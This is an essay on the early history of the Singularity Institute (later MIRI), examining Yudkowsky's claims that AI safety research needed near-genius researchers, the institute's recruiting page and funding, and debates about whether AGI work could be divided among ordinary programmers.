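# How intelligent did an AI safety researcher have to be? Early claims, the advice to donate instead, and their effects

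## The Singularity Institute and what it wanted researchers for

In the 2000s a small group, most of whom knew each other from internet mailing lists, tried to work out how to keep an artificial intelligence safe if it became more capable than any human. Their main organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American nonprofit called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Several of them, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, believed that people differ enormously in intelligence and that the research required someone near the top of the range. Some told most of their other readers to donate instead.

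For those readers the question was practical. For example, a programmer in 2005 with a decent degree and a steady salary might have read online about the dangers of AI and wanted to help. She could study the problem and apply to join the institute, or keep her job and donate part of her pay. Whether she was clever enough for the research depended on what the institute wanted researchers to do, and its plans had changed twice between 2000 and 2004.

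### A very small organisation

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. On its tax form, they said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, says he had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians mailing list. Its subscribers were largely transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Another list, SL4, started in February 2000 for discussing superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The programmer of 2005 would most likely have met the argument there. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there until February 2009, when he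 launched the community site LessWrong with his old posts as its first content. The institute soon considered LessWrong one of its main places to find recruits.

The institute was short of money. In November 2002 Yudkowsky appealed for new backers for his own post in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, which he signed "(Still a) Research Fellow". Hal Finney (2002) replied that he should list what he had accomplished in the past year or two and compare it with his goals, since any funder would want to see that. The institute did not hire its second full-time employee, the executive director Tyler Emerson, until March 2004.

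Two months later Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's bulletin, sought donors to match a $10,000 appeal for what he called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. He also thanked the donors of March and April by name. One person had given $7,000 and another $1,200. Five regular donors gave a total of $280 a month, and the largest of their monthly gifts was $150, so a programmer who sent $200 a month would have given more than any regular donor on the list. At the end of that year the institute had about $32,450 in hand, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of its tax filings. In the winter of 2005 to 2006 the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of other people's gifts, and the reviewer found that a few big donors supplied most of the revenue in the years that followed.

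### Seed AI and Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute meant to build an AI itself. In April 2001, Yudkowsky described its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the "seed AI" that would become the first AI beyond human level (*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation).

LessWrong defines a seed AI as a program that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Programmers write the first version, which may be much less intelligent than a person. It finds and adopts a better design for itself, which makes it slightly better at designing programs, so it can then find changes that the first version would have missed. The cycle continues until the program surpasses its makers. If this works, humans have to write only the first version, but they also get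 only one chance to choose its goals, or at least fewer chances as it grows more capable. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to remain reliably benevolent throughout this process, and for research on how to design one.

Yudkowsky's first plan called for many volunteers. In *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted a seed AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005, because he feared that somebody would first use nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, in a war that killed everyone. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. Volunteers would therefore develop the core architecture as open-source software, as they had developed Linux, and an industry selling AI tools for programmers would grow up around it and pay for further improvements. The nonprofit at the centre would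 start with one or two developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. A competent programmer with free evenings could clearly have contributed. Yudkowsky expected the volunteers to supply ideas as well as labour, and wrote that the project would need "all the intelligence we can get".

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had dropped most of this. In a note added to the plan, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources, and that the institute now intended to use a private research team. Early in 2001, when someone asked how to get involved, he said the institute would first obtain tax-exempt status, then make the design detailed enough for "highly intelligent engineers" to work on, then raise the money, and finally find and hire the engineers.

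The engineers had to be so good because an AI might not divide into parts that people could write separately, as most software does. A programmer can write the calendar in a payroll system without understanding payroll, as long as someone has specified the calendar's inputs and outputs. In July 2001, answering a question about the institute, Yudkowsky said that a part-time volunteer might take on any piece of the AI that the team could isolate and define in this way. But he did not expect to find such pieces in the parts of the work closest to cognitive science. He thought coding an AI would take "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". If so, the team could not give a weaker member a small, self-contained job, and its least able programmer would have to be nearly as good as its leader.

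This is the most substantial reason in the early posts for wanting only exceptional people, and it is a forecast about a kind of program that nobody had written. The institute gained little experience that could test it. In the same month it launched Flare, an open-source programming language meant for the AI project, but it shelved the work within a year, having decided that inventing a language at that stage showed ignorance of the underlying theory. That fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that nobody could yet identify the right pieces, but it fits equally well with the view that the theory was immature and that the pieces would become clear once somebody had improved it. Ten years later the institute still had not tested the forecast. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that their outreach was preparation for a Friendly AI team at some future date.

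The institute's plan also changed on safety. In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had treated speed as the priority. Some time between 2000 and 2003, he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. By May 2004, according to Emerson, the institute's policy was to start no project that could end humanity until it had proof that the net result would be good. Emerson said the framework for the AI was nearly complete, but the theory of Friendliness needed much more work. The institute was therefore looking for people who could help create a theory as well as people who could code. Its development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

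### Brilliance in the posts of 1998 to 2000

Yudkowsky already put great weight on individual ability before there was an institute to recruit for. Late in 1998, at nineteen, he told Eugene Leitl on a mailing list that he could build an intelligence beyond the human level for the price others had put on self-replicating machines. Leitl took that to be about a billion dollars at the low end. He objected to the words "I could build", saying that with a budget like that Yudkowsky would be a glorified administrator and the credit would belong to the team. "Don't be too sure of that", Yudkowsky answered. He wrote that he found organisations harder to design than computer architectures, but that the organising needed to free him for the work was far less demanding than designing a seed AI. His price was an intuitive guess from the number of programmers and the time they would need, so he was counting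 on a team even then, but he resisted the idea that the team would do the thinking.

Yudkowsky (2000) made a longer argument in April 2000 in *The Brin/Kelly challenge*, replying to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had asked how one might do the most good with a billion dollars in five years. Yudkowsky wrote that a gift to a popular cause is one more push on a system in which many large pushes already cancel out. He argued that new ideas have more leverage, because one research team can produce an invention that a billion people use, whereas it takes a million people to hand out food parcels to a billion. He concluded that a project hoping to succeed where others failed must have "either substantially more money or substantially more intelligence" than anyone had brought to the problem before. He said that if somebody gave him $10 million, he would spend it on AI.

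The conclusion is too strong. Cheaper computers, or a missing piece that someone has published in the meantime, can let a project succeed where richer and cleverer ones failed. Yudkowsky was also claiming less about test scores than the sentence may suggest. Through most of the post he contrasts intelligence with "brute force", meaning money and labour applied in familiar ways, and he uses "intelligence" for the originality of a plan as much as for the ability of the planner.

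Yudkowsky did bring IQ into the same post, in a proposal for a fund that would buy business ideas from people who didn't want to run a company. The difficulty was finding judges who could recognise a good idea among many bad ones. He suggested that for a trial period the fund might accept ideas only from a "knowably brilliant population", such as members of the Foresight Institute or people above some minimum IQ, but should take care not to exclude brilliant sixteen-year-olds. Such a cut-off saves the judges time without implying that people below it have nothing to offer. Elsewhere in the post, he argued that a world of six billion people could not really be short of original ideas. He blamed the apparent shortage on investors and philanthropists, who rarely listened to anyone outside their own circle.

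### How rare is a high IQ?

Talk of a minimum IQ means little without some idea of how many people would pass. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to others of the same age. Test publishers set the average at 100 and usually make one standard deviation, the unit of spread, equal to 15 points. If scores follow the normal curve, the familiar bell shape, the proportions at the top are these:

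| IQ at or above | Standard deviations above average | Share of people | Number among six billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 | 136 million |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 | 8 million |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 31,600 | 190,000 |

Each 15-point increase in the minimum reduces the number of people who qualify by a larger factor than the one before, first about 17 and then about 43. Small disagreements about the minimum therefore become large disagreements about how many people could do the work. These proportions describe the general population, and subscribers to a mailing list on the theory of AI were not a random sample of it.

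The bottom row of the table is mostly extrapolation. Publishers fix the scale by testing a sample of the public, and in a sample of 2,000 the curve predicts about three people at 145 or above and a 94 per cent chance of nobody at 160. An ordinary test also has too few hard questions near the top, so one or two careless slips can move a very able person's score several points. Because people above 145 outnumber people above 160 by about 43 to one, a recorded score of 160 more often overestimates someone a little lower than underestimates someone higher. A psychologist could apply a cut-off of 130 with reasonable confidence, but at 160 the test can barely distinguish between candidates. The "levels" Yudkowsky later wrote about in essays of 2008 had no defined unit.

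### Three claims that people ran together

Whether the programmer in 2005 should have avoided research depends on which of three claims one accepts, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The mildest claim is that, other things being equal, a more intelligent researcher gets further. Few people would dispute this, and on its own it gives her no reason to stay away, since even a small contribution helps. She would have to compare what her work might add with what donations from her salary might pay for.

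A different claim is that there is a minimum ability below which a person contributes nothing, however long they work. This would be true of safety research if Yudkowsky was right that the problem does not divide into parts. To the extent that it does divide, less able researchers could make up for some of the difference by working longer. The minimum, if there is one, also applies to a particular job. Emerson asked for "the very best we can find" for the development team, but the same bulletin included a request for graphic designers, promoters and writers, with no standard set for them.

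The claim that people below the minimum do harm by trying needs a further premise, because someone who merely contributes nothing does no harm. The theory of seed AI provided the premise that a builder who gets the program's goals wrong may be unable to correct them once it has become more capable than its makers. This argument applies most strongly to someone who builds and runs such a program, and much less to someone who writes a mistaken paper about Friendliness, because colleagues can find the mistake before anyone runs anything. A weak assistant could still use up hours of supervision that an institute with two researchers did not have. The recruiting page to which Emerson sent applicants, which Yudkowsky had written in about 2003, was for people who wanted to build AI.

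## The 2003 recruiting page for seed AI programmers

Yudkowsky wrote "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" for people who hoped to join the team that would write the institute's AI, and posted it on the SL4 mailing list's wiki. In May 2004 Emerson linked to it in the bulletin as "Team member requirements" and asked anyone who thought they might be suitable to read it before getting in touch. He wanted people who knew both software engineering and cognitive science, and told volunteers that good ones might start immediately, part-time or full-time.

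The quotations below come from *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), in which Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who writes about effective altruism, copied passages from the page after a machine-learning researcher had cited it to him as the work of a crank. Kaufman dates the page to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24, but in a LessWrong discussion in late 2009 a commenter put it at about 2002, and Yudkowsky agreed. Both dates may be right, since a wiki page is easy to revise. Emerson linked to the page on 18 May 2004, so it cannot be later than that. It is probably not much earlier than 2002, because Yudkowsky wrote that the team would probably program in Java, and he is unlikely to have planned that while the institute was still developing its own language, Flare.

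By then people had been offering to help for some time. In April 2001 Gonzalez (2001), in *full-time open-source AI volunteer*, told a mailing list that he had lost his job as a web developer a month earlier and would gladly work full-time on "Coding a Transhuman AI", Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI. He wanted to continue even after he found another job. Within a week Jerry Mitchell, a novice who had struggled with the programming language C, asked the same list whether he should try to catch up and how else he might help. Adrian Tymes answered that he kept seeing this question. The institute had one full-time researcher, and replying carefully to each volunteer would have taken a lot of his time.

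### Geniuses, hackers and donors

Yudkowsky set an extremely high standard for programmers who would work on the core of the AI. One reader recalled in 2009 that Yudkowsky had explained for several pages why even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough.

He also expected that the team could separate some tasks from the deep questions of AI. He wrote that any decent "True Hacker" (in the older sense of a gifted and devoted programmer) would be able to understand and do these tasks, so there might be "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses". He told readers to expect very tight competition for those slots. He would choose mainly by programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output", though some knowledge of cognitive science would help.

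The standard for these jobs was high because there were few of them. If any decent hacker could do the work, then a hacker who lost the competition could have done it too, and the institute would have turned her away because it had too few such tasks or too little money. The programmer of 2005 might well have been rejected despite being good enough to contribute, and she could easily have concluded that she lacked the minimum ability. She could at least have judged her own chances, because programming experience and steady output show up in a person's past work.

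Yudkowsky had little respect for academic training in AI. He wrote that he was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", but that he would not hold a reckless youth against anyone and a doctorate should not permanently disqualify a person. He was joking, but he did hold a low opinion of the degree, and Kaufman's extract includes no reason for it. A likely reason is that academic AI at the time concentrated on narrow problems, so a doctoral student would have spent years learning not to work on general intelligence.

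Yudkowsky counted a doctorate in AI against applicants, even though people who have one have already been selected for ability several times, so he was not simply ranking applicants by intelligence. He risked losing knowledge the project needed, since these people were the most likely to know which approaches others had tried and why they had failed.

Readers who were neither geniuses nor outstanding hackers could give money. In 2009 one such reader summed up the page as offering only two options, donating or trying for one of the few nongenius places. The institute also used other kinds of help. In the bulletin that carried the link, Emerson thanked nine volunteers by name, one of whom had made progress every week for eight weeks, and announced an online volunteers' meeting every Sunday evening. People who read only the recruiting page would have had a poorer idea of how they could help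 than those who read the bulletin.

Yudkowsky then said he had written much of this "for the express purpose of scaring people away", but that it was true to the best of his knowledge. He added that much of it was also obvious to anyone with a sharp sense of "Singularity ethics" (the singularity is the creation of an intelligence greater than human). He said the people the institute would eventually hire did not need to read the whole page, because "for them a hint was enough to fill in the rest of the pattern".

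This is a rough reconstruction of his argument from the page and from what he and the institute wrote elsewhere in those years. A team cannot divide the core of a seed AI into pieces for ordinary programmers to write separately, and it may get no chance to correct a serious mistake. So the team must be small and consist of extraordinary people. Those people will recognise themselves from a hint, so the institute loses nobody it needs by frightening the others away.

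### Could ordinary programmers take a share?

On the page, Yudkowsky set aside the tasks that a team could separate from the deep issues, implying that it could not separate the rest. In July 2001 he had been more explicit about dividing the work. A mailing list member who signed as Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers shared open-source code. He also asked whether having ten or twenty people work part-time under the institute's guidance could harm the mission.

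Yudkowsky answered that the institute might share some of its tools, but that the AI itself was unsuitable for open source. He gave three reasons, which he said he had learned from reading the open-source advocate Eric Raymond. First, open-source volunteers do best with something people already understand, and he noted that Linux was not the first system of its type. Second, volunteers are hard to attract until a program runs and does something impressive, and a general intelligence might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything at all. Third, an AI would probably need "a very tightly knit team", especially at the start, while open source suits a scattered group working in rough coordination.

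About two hours later Reason replied that in every project he had known, at least 80 per cent of the programming time went on finishing parts that somebody had already specified and prototyped. He agreed that a close team should lay out the design, and said it should then publish a framework, with definitions of how the parts connect, and see who turned up to write the components. He admitted that he knew comparatively little about AI, but saw no reason why an AI should not consist of components.

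The two men disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Yudkowsky answered that afternoon with his concession about part-time volunteers, though he expected the problem to expand as the team tried to solve it. So they differed over how much of the program would consist of pieces that such volunteers could write, and how soon. Reason's method works as long as the connections between the parts stay the same. If a volunteer spends a month writing a memory component and the core team then changes what the memory is for, her work is wasted.

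This is a good argument for hiring ordinary programmers late, but it does not show that they could never help. Two of Yudkowsky's three reasons weaken as a project advances, because the builders come to understand the problem better and eventually have a program to show. Only the third, the need for a tightly knit team, might last, and he thought even that need was greatest at the beginning.

Other people building AIs were more optimistic about dividing the work. In April 2001, someone on the same list suggested that a framework might let many people contribute without breaking the system, and Ben Goertzel replied that he hoped to release one later that year. He had led an AI project that peaked at 50 scientists and engineers, and he thought turning its software into a real AI would take 15 to 30 people one to three years.

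Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence could support either side. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) describes a mind as a system of specialised, interdependent processes on five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. If the processes depend closely on one another, someone programming concepts has to know how thoughts use them and what the senses supply. But because the processes are specialised, a manager could also assign them to different people. The institute still based its design on this theory in 2004, but by about 2006 Yudkowsky no longer considered it useful for building an AI.

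The question came up again in September 2005, when Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, moved an argument to SL4 from a smaller list for aspiring builders. Michael Wilson, who had led commercial software teams, had written there that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of a human mind, "just doesn't modularise well". He meant that people working on one part also need to know how the other parts work internally. He had tried designing an AGI with other people and found that this did not work for anything beyond trivial designs, at least while the field was in its infancy. He would not be surprised if the first AGI came from a single "mad genius", perhaps with a team that followed the architect's instructions and designed the supporting systems.

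Corwin thought there was no evidence for this. He could not name anyone who had supplied both the new theory and the complex final design of any important part of the modern world. Google's founders had not designed its computer cluster, its file system or MapReduce, which spreads a calculation over many machines, though people might credit the company to two graduate students with a simple idea. Those systems had shaped Google in ways the founders did not plan. Corwin conceded that an AI would be more interconnected than most software, and he didn't want a team as large as a Microsoft business unit. But he wanted several people doing significant work on the core, because a single person gets stuck, runs out of ideas, or prefers interesting problems to necessary ones.

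Later that day Stephen Reed (2005), in *Development models*, described how Cycorp worked. The company, based in Austin, Texas, was developing Cyc, an AI project begun in the mid-1980s. Its staff wrote out commonsense knowledge in a formal language. About 50 people worked there, and Reed listed ten of their specialities, including linguistics, philosophy and grant writing. Before he joined in 1999, he had hoped that one motivated person could build an AGI from published research and open-source software. After six years there, he had concluded that it would take a large team, because the work required specialised knowledge in many fields and a lone inventor could get stuck in any one of them.

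None of these people had built an AGI, so their experience is weak evidence about how to build one. Wilson's failures show that his groups could not divide the work on those particular designs. Cycorp shows that 50 people can divide the work on one design, but Reed acknowledged that most of SL4 thought it was the wrong design. Google had an advantage because everyone knew what a search engine should do.

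Later experience is strong evidence against the claim as a forecast about building a capable AI. Organisations with hundreds of engineers built large language models, which came much closer to general ability than anything discussed on SL4. Many of those engineers handle data, hardware or training software and need no theory of intelligence. Whether a large staff can divide the work of making such a system safe is a separate question. It was the one the institute cared about most, but it hardly came up in the mailing-list exchanges.

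### Mistakes that nobody could correct

The claim that mistakes are irreversible does not appear in any of the passages Kaufman copied, so attributing it to the page is an inference. But it was the institute's general position, and the page's severity is hard to explain without it, since most employers who hire a mediocre programmer expect to find the bugs later. In a 2004 essay on what a Friendly AI should aim for, Yudkowsky wrote that "you need to win on every critical stage of the problem".

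This could justify a demanding standard, because a small difference in reliability at each stage can greatly change a project's chance of success. Suppose a project has ten critical stages, each independent of the others. A good team that gets each stage right 90 per cent of the time will get all ten right about 35 per cent of the time. A team that gets each stage right 99 per cent of the time will get all ten right about 90 per cent of the time.

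A team can also make each stage more reliable by adding reviewers instead of hiring more brilliant people. If a reviewer catches half of the good team's mistakes, its success rate at each stage rises from 90 to 95 per cent, and its chance of completing all ten stages rises from 35 to 60 per cent. A second reviewer who independently catches half of the remaining mistakes raises that chance to 78 per cent. Reviewers have to understand the design well enough to spot mistakes, but they don't have to be able to invent it. Mathematicians often check proofs that they could not have found. So the danger of an irreversible mistake is also a reason to employ more people of somewhat lower ability, if the team uses them to check the work.

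The calculation overstates the value of reviewers, because people who all learned the subject from the same few essays are likely to miss the same mistakes, and a second reviewer then adds much less. An institute worried about this would have had a reason to recruit from outside its own circle, even among people with doctorates in AI.

The danger was also some way off, because in May 2004 the institute was not yet ready to build anything. New team members would have started with work that their colleagues could still correct, so the risk of an irreversible mistake was little reason to turn them away at that stage.

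### From a hard problem to a small team

Yudkowsky explicitly said that the core team had to be extraordinary. The claim that it also had to be small is partly inferred from his remarks about a tightly knit team. A small team would make sense if everyone had to understand everything, because every pair of colleagues would have to maintain a common understanding of the design. A team of five has ten pairs, while a team of twenty has 190. A leader limited to five people would naturally want the best five.

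Even so, it does not follow that all five must be geniuses. Wilson agreed with Yudkowsky that the work could not be divided, but he concluded that the team needed only one genius to design the AI. The others would carry out the design and had to be good enough to follow it.

Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the premise that other people cannot understand the design unless they could nearly have produced it themselves. Wilson partly supplied this premise when he wrote that AGI was extremely difficult to explain. The premise is usually false in established sciences. Physics students learn relativity in a term, though very few of them could have discovered it. It is more plausible when a theory is unfinished, because the theorist cannot explain what he has not yet worked out and needs colleagues who can help him do so. The institute was still in that position in 2004. The case for exceptional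 colleagues was therefore strongest for the first few theorists, and it would have weakened once they had something clear enough to teach.

Corwin's point about getting stuck also bears on how to choose the five. If the main danger is that a theorist gets stuck in his own ideas, a colleague who thinks differently may help more than an equally brilliant one who thinks the same way. The institute had two confirmed members on its development team, so for most of its places the alternative to an able applicant was nobody, rather than a genius. Supervising her would still have taken time and effort, but that is a reason to take people on trial, not to require genius.

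### Would the right people recognise themselves?

Yudkowsky stated that the right people needed only a hint, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody had written a seed AI, so no reader could judge herself by past success or failure at the job. "Genius" has no agreed threshold, so a reader who wondered whether the word applied to her had to rely on her general opinion of herself. Both she and the institute would have learned more about her ability from her attempt at a sample problem.

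Some very able readers doubt their ability and stay away, as several told the institute in 2009. Others are overconfident, and Yudkowsky seems to have had them in mind. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he complained that most people who aspired to build an AGI or a Friendly AI were "so utterly unsuited to the task" that nobody could imagine it without seeing it firsthand. He also noted that nobody has to pass a professional test before talking about the morality of AI.

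A forbidding page is an easy substitute for such a test, but it is badly suited to the people Yudkowsky was complaining about. Someone who believes he can easily solve a problem nobody has solved will assume he is one of the geniuses the institute wants. Such a warning mainly deters readers who already doubt themselves, including many of the more careful ones. The institute could not easily discover this from its applications, because the people it had put off didn't apply.

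Some readers may also have recognized the page's ideas quickly because they were familiar with them, not because they were brilliant. Yudkowsky wrote that much of the page was obvious to anyone with a sharp sense of Singularity ethics. The easiest way to acquire that sense was to read the same mailing lists for several years. A regular subscriber of moderate ability could have filled in the rest of the page from a hint, while a brilliant mathematician who had never heard of seed AI could not, at least on the first day. Yudkowsky may have partly wanted this, since a shared outlook matters in a team that might build something dangerous. Emerson too asked specifically for "Singularitarians", people committed to bringing the singularity about. But a reader who failed to see why the page was obvious could not tell whether she lacked the outlook or the ability.

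### Yudkowsky's later comments

In late 2009 the institute was recruiting much more openly. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, invited LessWrong readers to work on its projects. Fifteen of them had spent part of the previous summer in a shared house in Santa Clara, California. When the old page came up in the discussion of her call, Yudkowsky said it was for people who wanted to be on the final programming team, not for everyone who wanted to work for the institute in some capacity. He was certain it needed updating, but he had not looked at it in a long while.

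The 2004 bulletin supports him about the page's scope, because Emerson linked to it only in his appeal for developers. But more than five years after Yudkowsky wrote the page, it was still influencing people who weren't considering joining a final programming team.

In the same discussion he said he had chosen Java because he wanted a language that was fast, could use many processors at once, ran programs in a secure sandbox and had been tested by a large company, and above all because he wanted to avoid C++. At the time he expected the program to be much larger. By 2009 he thought that AI was "not a coding problem", and that anyone who could write one at all could write the code parts in C. He expected much of the difficulty to lie in getting the AI to reason about its own code and prove things about it. If he was right, less of the work was of the kind he had once reserved for good hackers,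 and a strong programmer without mathematical gifts had even less to offer the core team than before.

He also admitted that Salamon and some of her colleagues were better at cooperating than he was, and that he could work with a much more restricted set of people. This is a reason for a narrow standard that is unrelated to the nature of seed AI. A leader who can work only with people who think very much as he does will need such people whatever the problem is, and another leader might find a use for many of those he turns away. Nobody had taken this into account in the 2001 or 2005 exchanges about dividing the work.

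In 2017 Kaufman wrote to ask Yudkowsky whether he had thought the page was reasonable at the time. Kaufman compared the question to asking a scientist about a paper from 2003. The scientist might say that he would no longer put it that way, that the conclusions weren't great and that science had moved on, or he might retract the paper. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and said his view was closer to the first. In saying so, he accepted that the conclusions had not held up well, but Kaufman, who summarized the reply briefly, doesn't report which ones Yudkowsky would have changed.

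## Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on levels of intelligence

On the recruiting page, Yudkowsky asked for geniuses without explaining how to recognise one. He came closer to explaining this about five years later, in three essays that he posted on Overcoming Bias, one a day, from 26 to 28 September 2008. He compared himself with a physicist and a mathematician he admired, ranked investors, executives and AI researchers he had met, and described a volunteer he considered hopeless. He expected the essays to annoy people, and warned readers who had disliked one to skip the next.

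### Jaynes, Conway and Yudkowsky

*The Level Above Mine* is mostly about Yudkowsky's own limits. He had lent a friend, Mike Li, a book on probability theory by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. After reading some of it, Li compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire (in fantasy novels, vampires grow more powerful with age). Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and Li said, a little awkwardly, that he didn't. Yudkowsky also asked Marcello Herreshoff, who knew him well, whether anyone Herreshoff had met seemed to have substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named John Conway, a famous mathematician he had met at a summer maths camp.

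Yudkowsky could think of three explanations. Perhaps Herreshoff had never seen him work on a subject he knew as thoroughly as Conway knew mathematics. Perhaps Conway's mind was specialised for mathematics and would do less well at AI. Or perhaps Conway was simply more intelligent in every respect, and a young person with his gifts could learn the basics from Yudkowsky and then surpass him. Yudkowsky said he had accepted this last possibility and was writing partly to help such a person. He also worried that he had spent too much of his youth arranging support for his work instead of studying mathematics.

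At the end, Yudkowsky refused to console himself with the thought that he might be less brilliant than Jaynes or Conway but could still do important things in his field, because "that's not how it works". He was talking about himself, but a reader who knew she was less able than he was could hardly help applying the remark to herself, and with more force.

The essay contains no argument for the remark, but Yudkowsky gave part of one in the comments. A reader had pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamming, in a well-known talk on doing important research, held the view that Yudkowsky was rejecting. Yudkowsky replied that it was easy to talk about the importance of effort if you were Hamming. He compared ability to the ante in poker, the stake that each player puts up before the deal. Players who can afford the ante can tell each other that it matters little and that skill decides the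 game, but someone who can't afford it never gets any cards. When Robin Hanson said that Yudkowsky put too much faith in mathematics, Yudkowsky answered that the next problems he had to solve would need more of it than he had used so far.

The poker comparison depends on somebody knowing the ante, and nobody knew how hard Friendly AI was. One commenter observed that this uncertainty was much larger than any uncertainty about Yudkowsky's abilities. Another wrote that if only people as clever as Jaynes had ever made progress, humanity would have got nowhere, since most scientific progress is incremental. That seems right for most fields, but it doesn't settle the matter for a field where nothing works until somebody finds one very difficult theory, which is the kind of field Yudkowsky believed he was working in.

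### Investors and executives

In "Competent Elites", published the next day, Yudkowsky claimed that people near the top of business and science are more intelligent than most, not merely better connected. He had grown up thinking of venture capitalists as fools in suits. Then he heard Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, compare defences against hostile nanomachines to an immune system. Yudkowsky planned to criticise the analogy, but the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson asked his question first and refuted it more thoroughly. Jurvetson explained that natural viruses face a trade-off between harming their hosts and spreading to new ones, and that greater interconnection had led to larger pandemics.

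Yudkowsky also went to a private gathering where about half the guests were chief executives. He found that they understood difficult topics faster than most people, made fewer mistakes and were more willing to adopt other people's suggestions. They even seemed "happier and more alive". He repeatedly warned that his sample was extremely biased, because he only attended gatherings organised by the kind of person who would invite him.

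Christopher Monsour, a reader, called this banal. He doubted that many educated people thought hedge-fund managers and the heads of large companies were no more intelligent than average. Yudkowsky said he had expected more protest. Monsour suggested that the essay on Jaynes had caused more because Yudkowsky had broken a convention against praising one's own intelligence in it.

The claim is probably true in this mild form, but it doesn't help much with choosing researchers, because it is about the average difference between two groups and an institute has to judge one applicant at a time. Yudkowsky also tied success in business to something besides intelligence, which he tentatively called "functioning without recourse", meaning doing a job with nobody above you to correct your mistakes or take over.

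### The chemist and the AGI builders

Yudkowsky began *Above-Average AI Scientists* with a volunteer who seemed nice and was eager to start on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had trouble explaining to him "that he didn't have a hope". The man replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find anyone to help.

Yudkowsky didn't say what work the man had offered to do or how he had judged the man's ability. He used the reply to illustrate how hard it is to see the grades above one's own. He added that there may be grades above even the best person in the world that nobody has reached. He doubted, for example, that the best physicist in ancient Greece could have imagined a Newton. On this view, how able a researcher must be depends on the problem, even when better applicants are scarce. The volunteer still had a fair point, because an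 institute will get no research done if it turns away everyone below a standard that perhaps nobody meets.

The rest of the essay is about people trying to build AGI, most of whom weren't working on safety. At an early AGI conference, Yudkowsky sat at lunch with the head of a funded project inside a major corporation. The man had better credentials and more experience than Yudkowsky, and probably at least three times his salary, but he was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody had to pass any test to start an AGI project. He thought the typical attendee at these conferences was an above-average scientist, but below the level of Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.

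He explained this as a selection effect. In the early days someone as able as McCarthy would try to build AGI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 someone like Norvig knew what he could and couldn't do, and had a successful career in mainstream AI. AGI now attracted people who had not understood the difficulty. Yudkowsky said that comparing himself with these people when he was young had made him far too impressed with himself.

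Yudkowsky exempted anyone who "speaks fluent Bayesian", but only if the reader making the exemption was fluent too. Bayes's rule is a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. You multiply the prior odds of a hypothesis by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A fluent Bayesian reasons this way out of habit. The exemption is odd in an essay about levels, because a person can learn the rule. A commenter from Lithuania, who called himself a totally average student, asked whether it was worth his time to study it. Someone replied that it was, if he could follow the mathematics without incredible difficulty.

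Yudkowsky also said that AGI researchers were not dangerous as individuals. He worried about "the mob of them", who could share their partial successes until these added up to an AI, much as natural selection had produced human intelligence by keeping its lucky accidents. He expected them to have about as much control over the result as natural selection had. He therefore accepted that many ordinary researchers could build an AI together, but denied that they could make it safe in the same way, because safety requires precise control, which they can't get by accumulating things that happen to work.

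The essays contain these rankings, among others:

| Person or group | Where Yudkowsky placed them | What he had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| E. T. Jaynes | Above himself | Jaynes's book |
| Rodney Brooks, a roboticist | Jurvetson's level or higher | A talk and a short conversation |
| Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher | Probably not below Norvig or McCarthy | Conversations, some about mathematics |
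| Peter Norvig and John McCarthy | Above the typical AGI researcher | Meeting them, and their websites |
| Typical people at AGI conferences | Level with partners at lesser-known investment firms | Meeting them at conferences |
| Members of Congress | Level with the same partners | Having met a few |
| Ordinary researchers at one mainstream AI conference | One level below people at AGI conferences | Posters, papers, talks and lunch, until he left early |

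### Who can see a higher level?

In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky stated as a general rule that people can't distinguish between levels too far above their own. His example was a stranger who earnestly told him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. This is poor evidence for the rule, because really bright people usually do go to college, as Jaynes and Conway did. The stranger may have judged Yudkowsky's ability well but known nothing about his circumstances.

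Yudkowsky suggested that people more than about one standard deviation above you might start to blur together, and called this "just a cool-sounding wild guess". A day later, in "Competent Elites", he wondered whether journalists failed to notice how able executives were because "you can't discriminate more than one level above your own". He now stated the limit as a level, which has no defined size, instead of a standard deviation, and no longer called it a guess.

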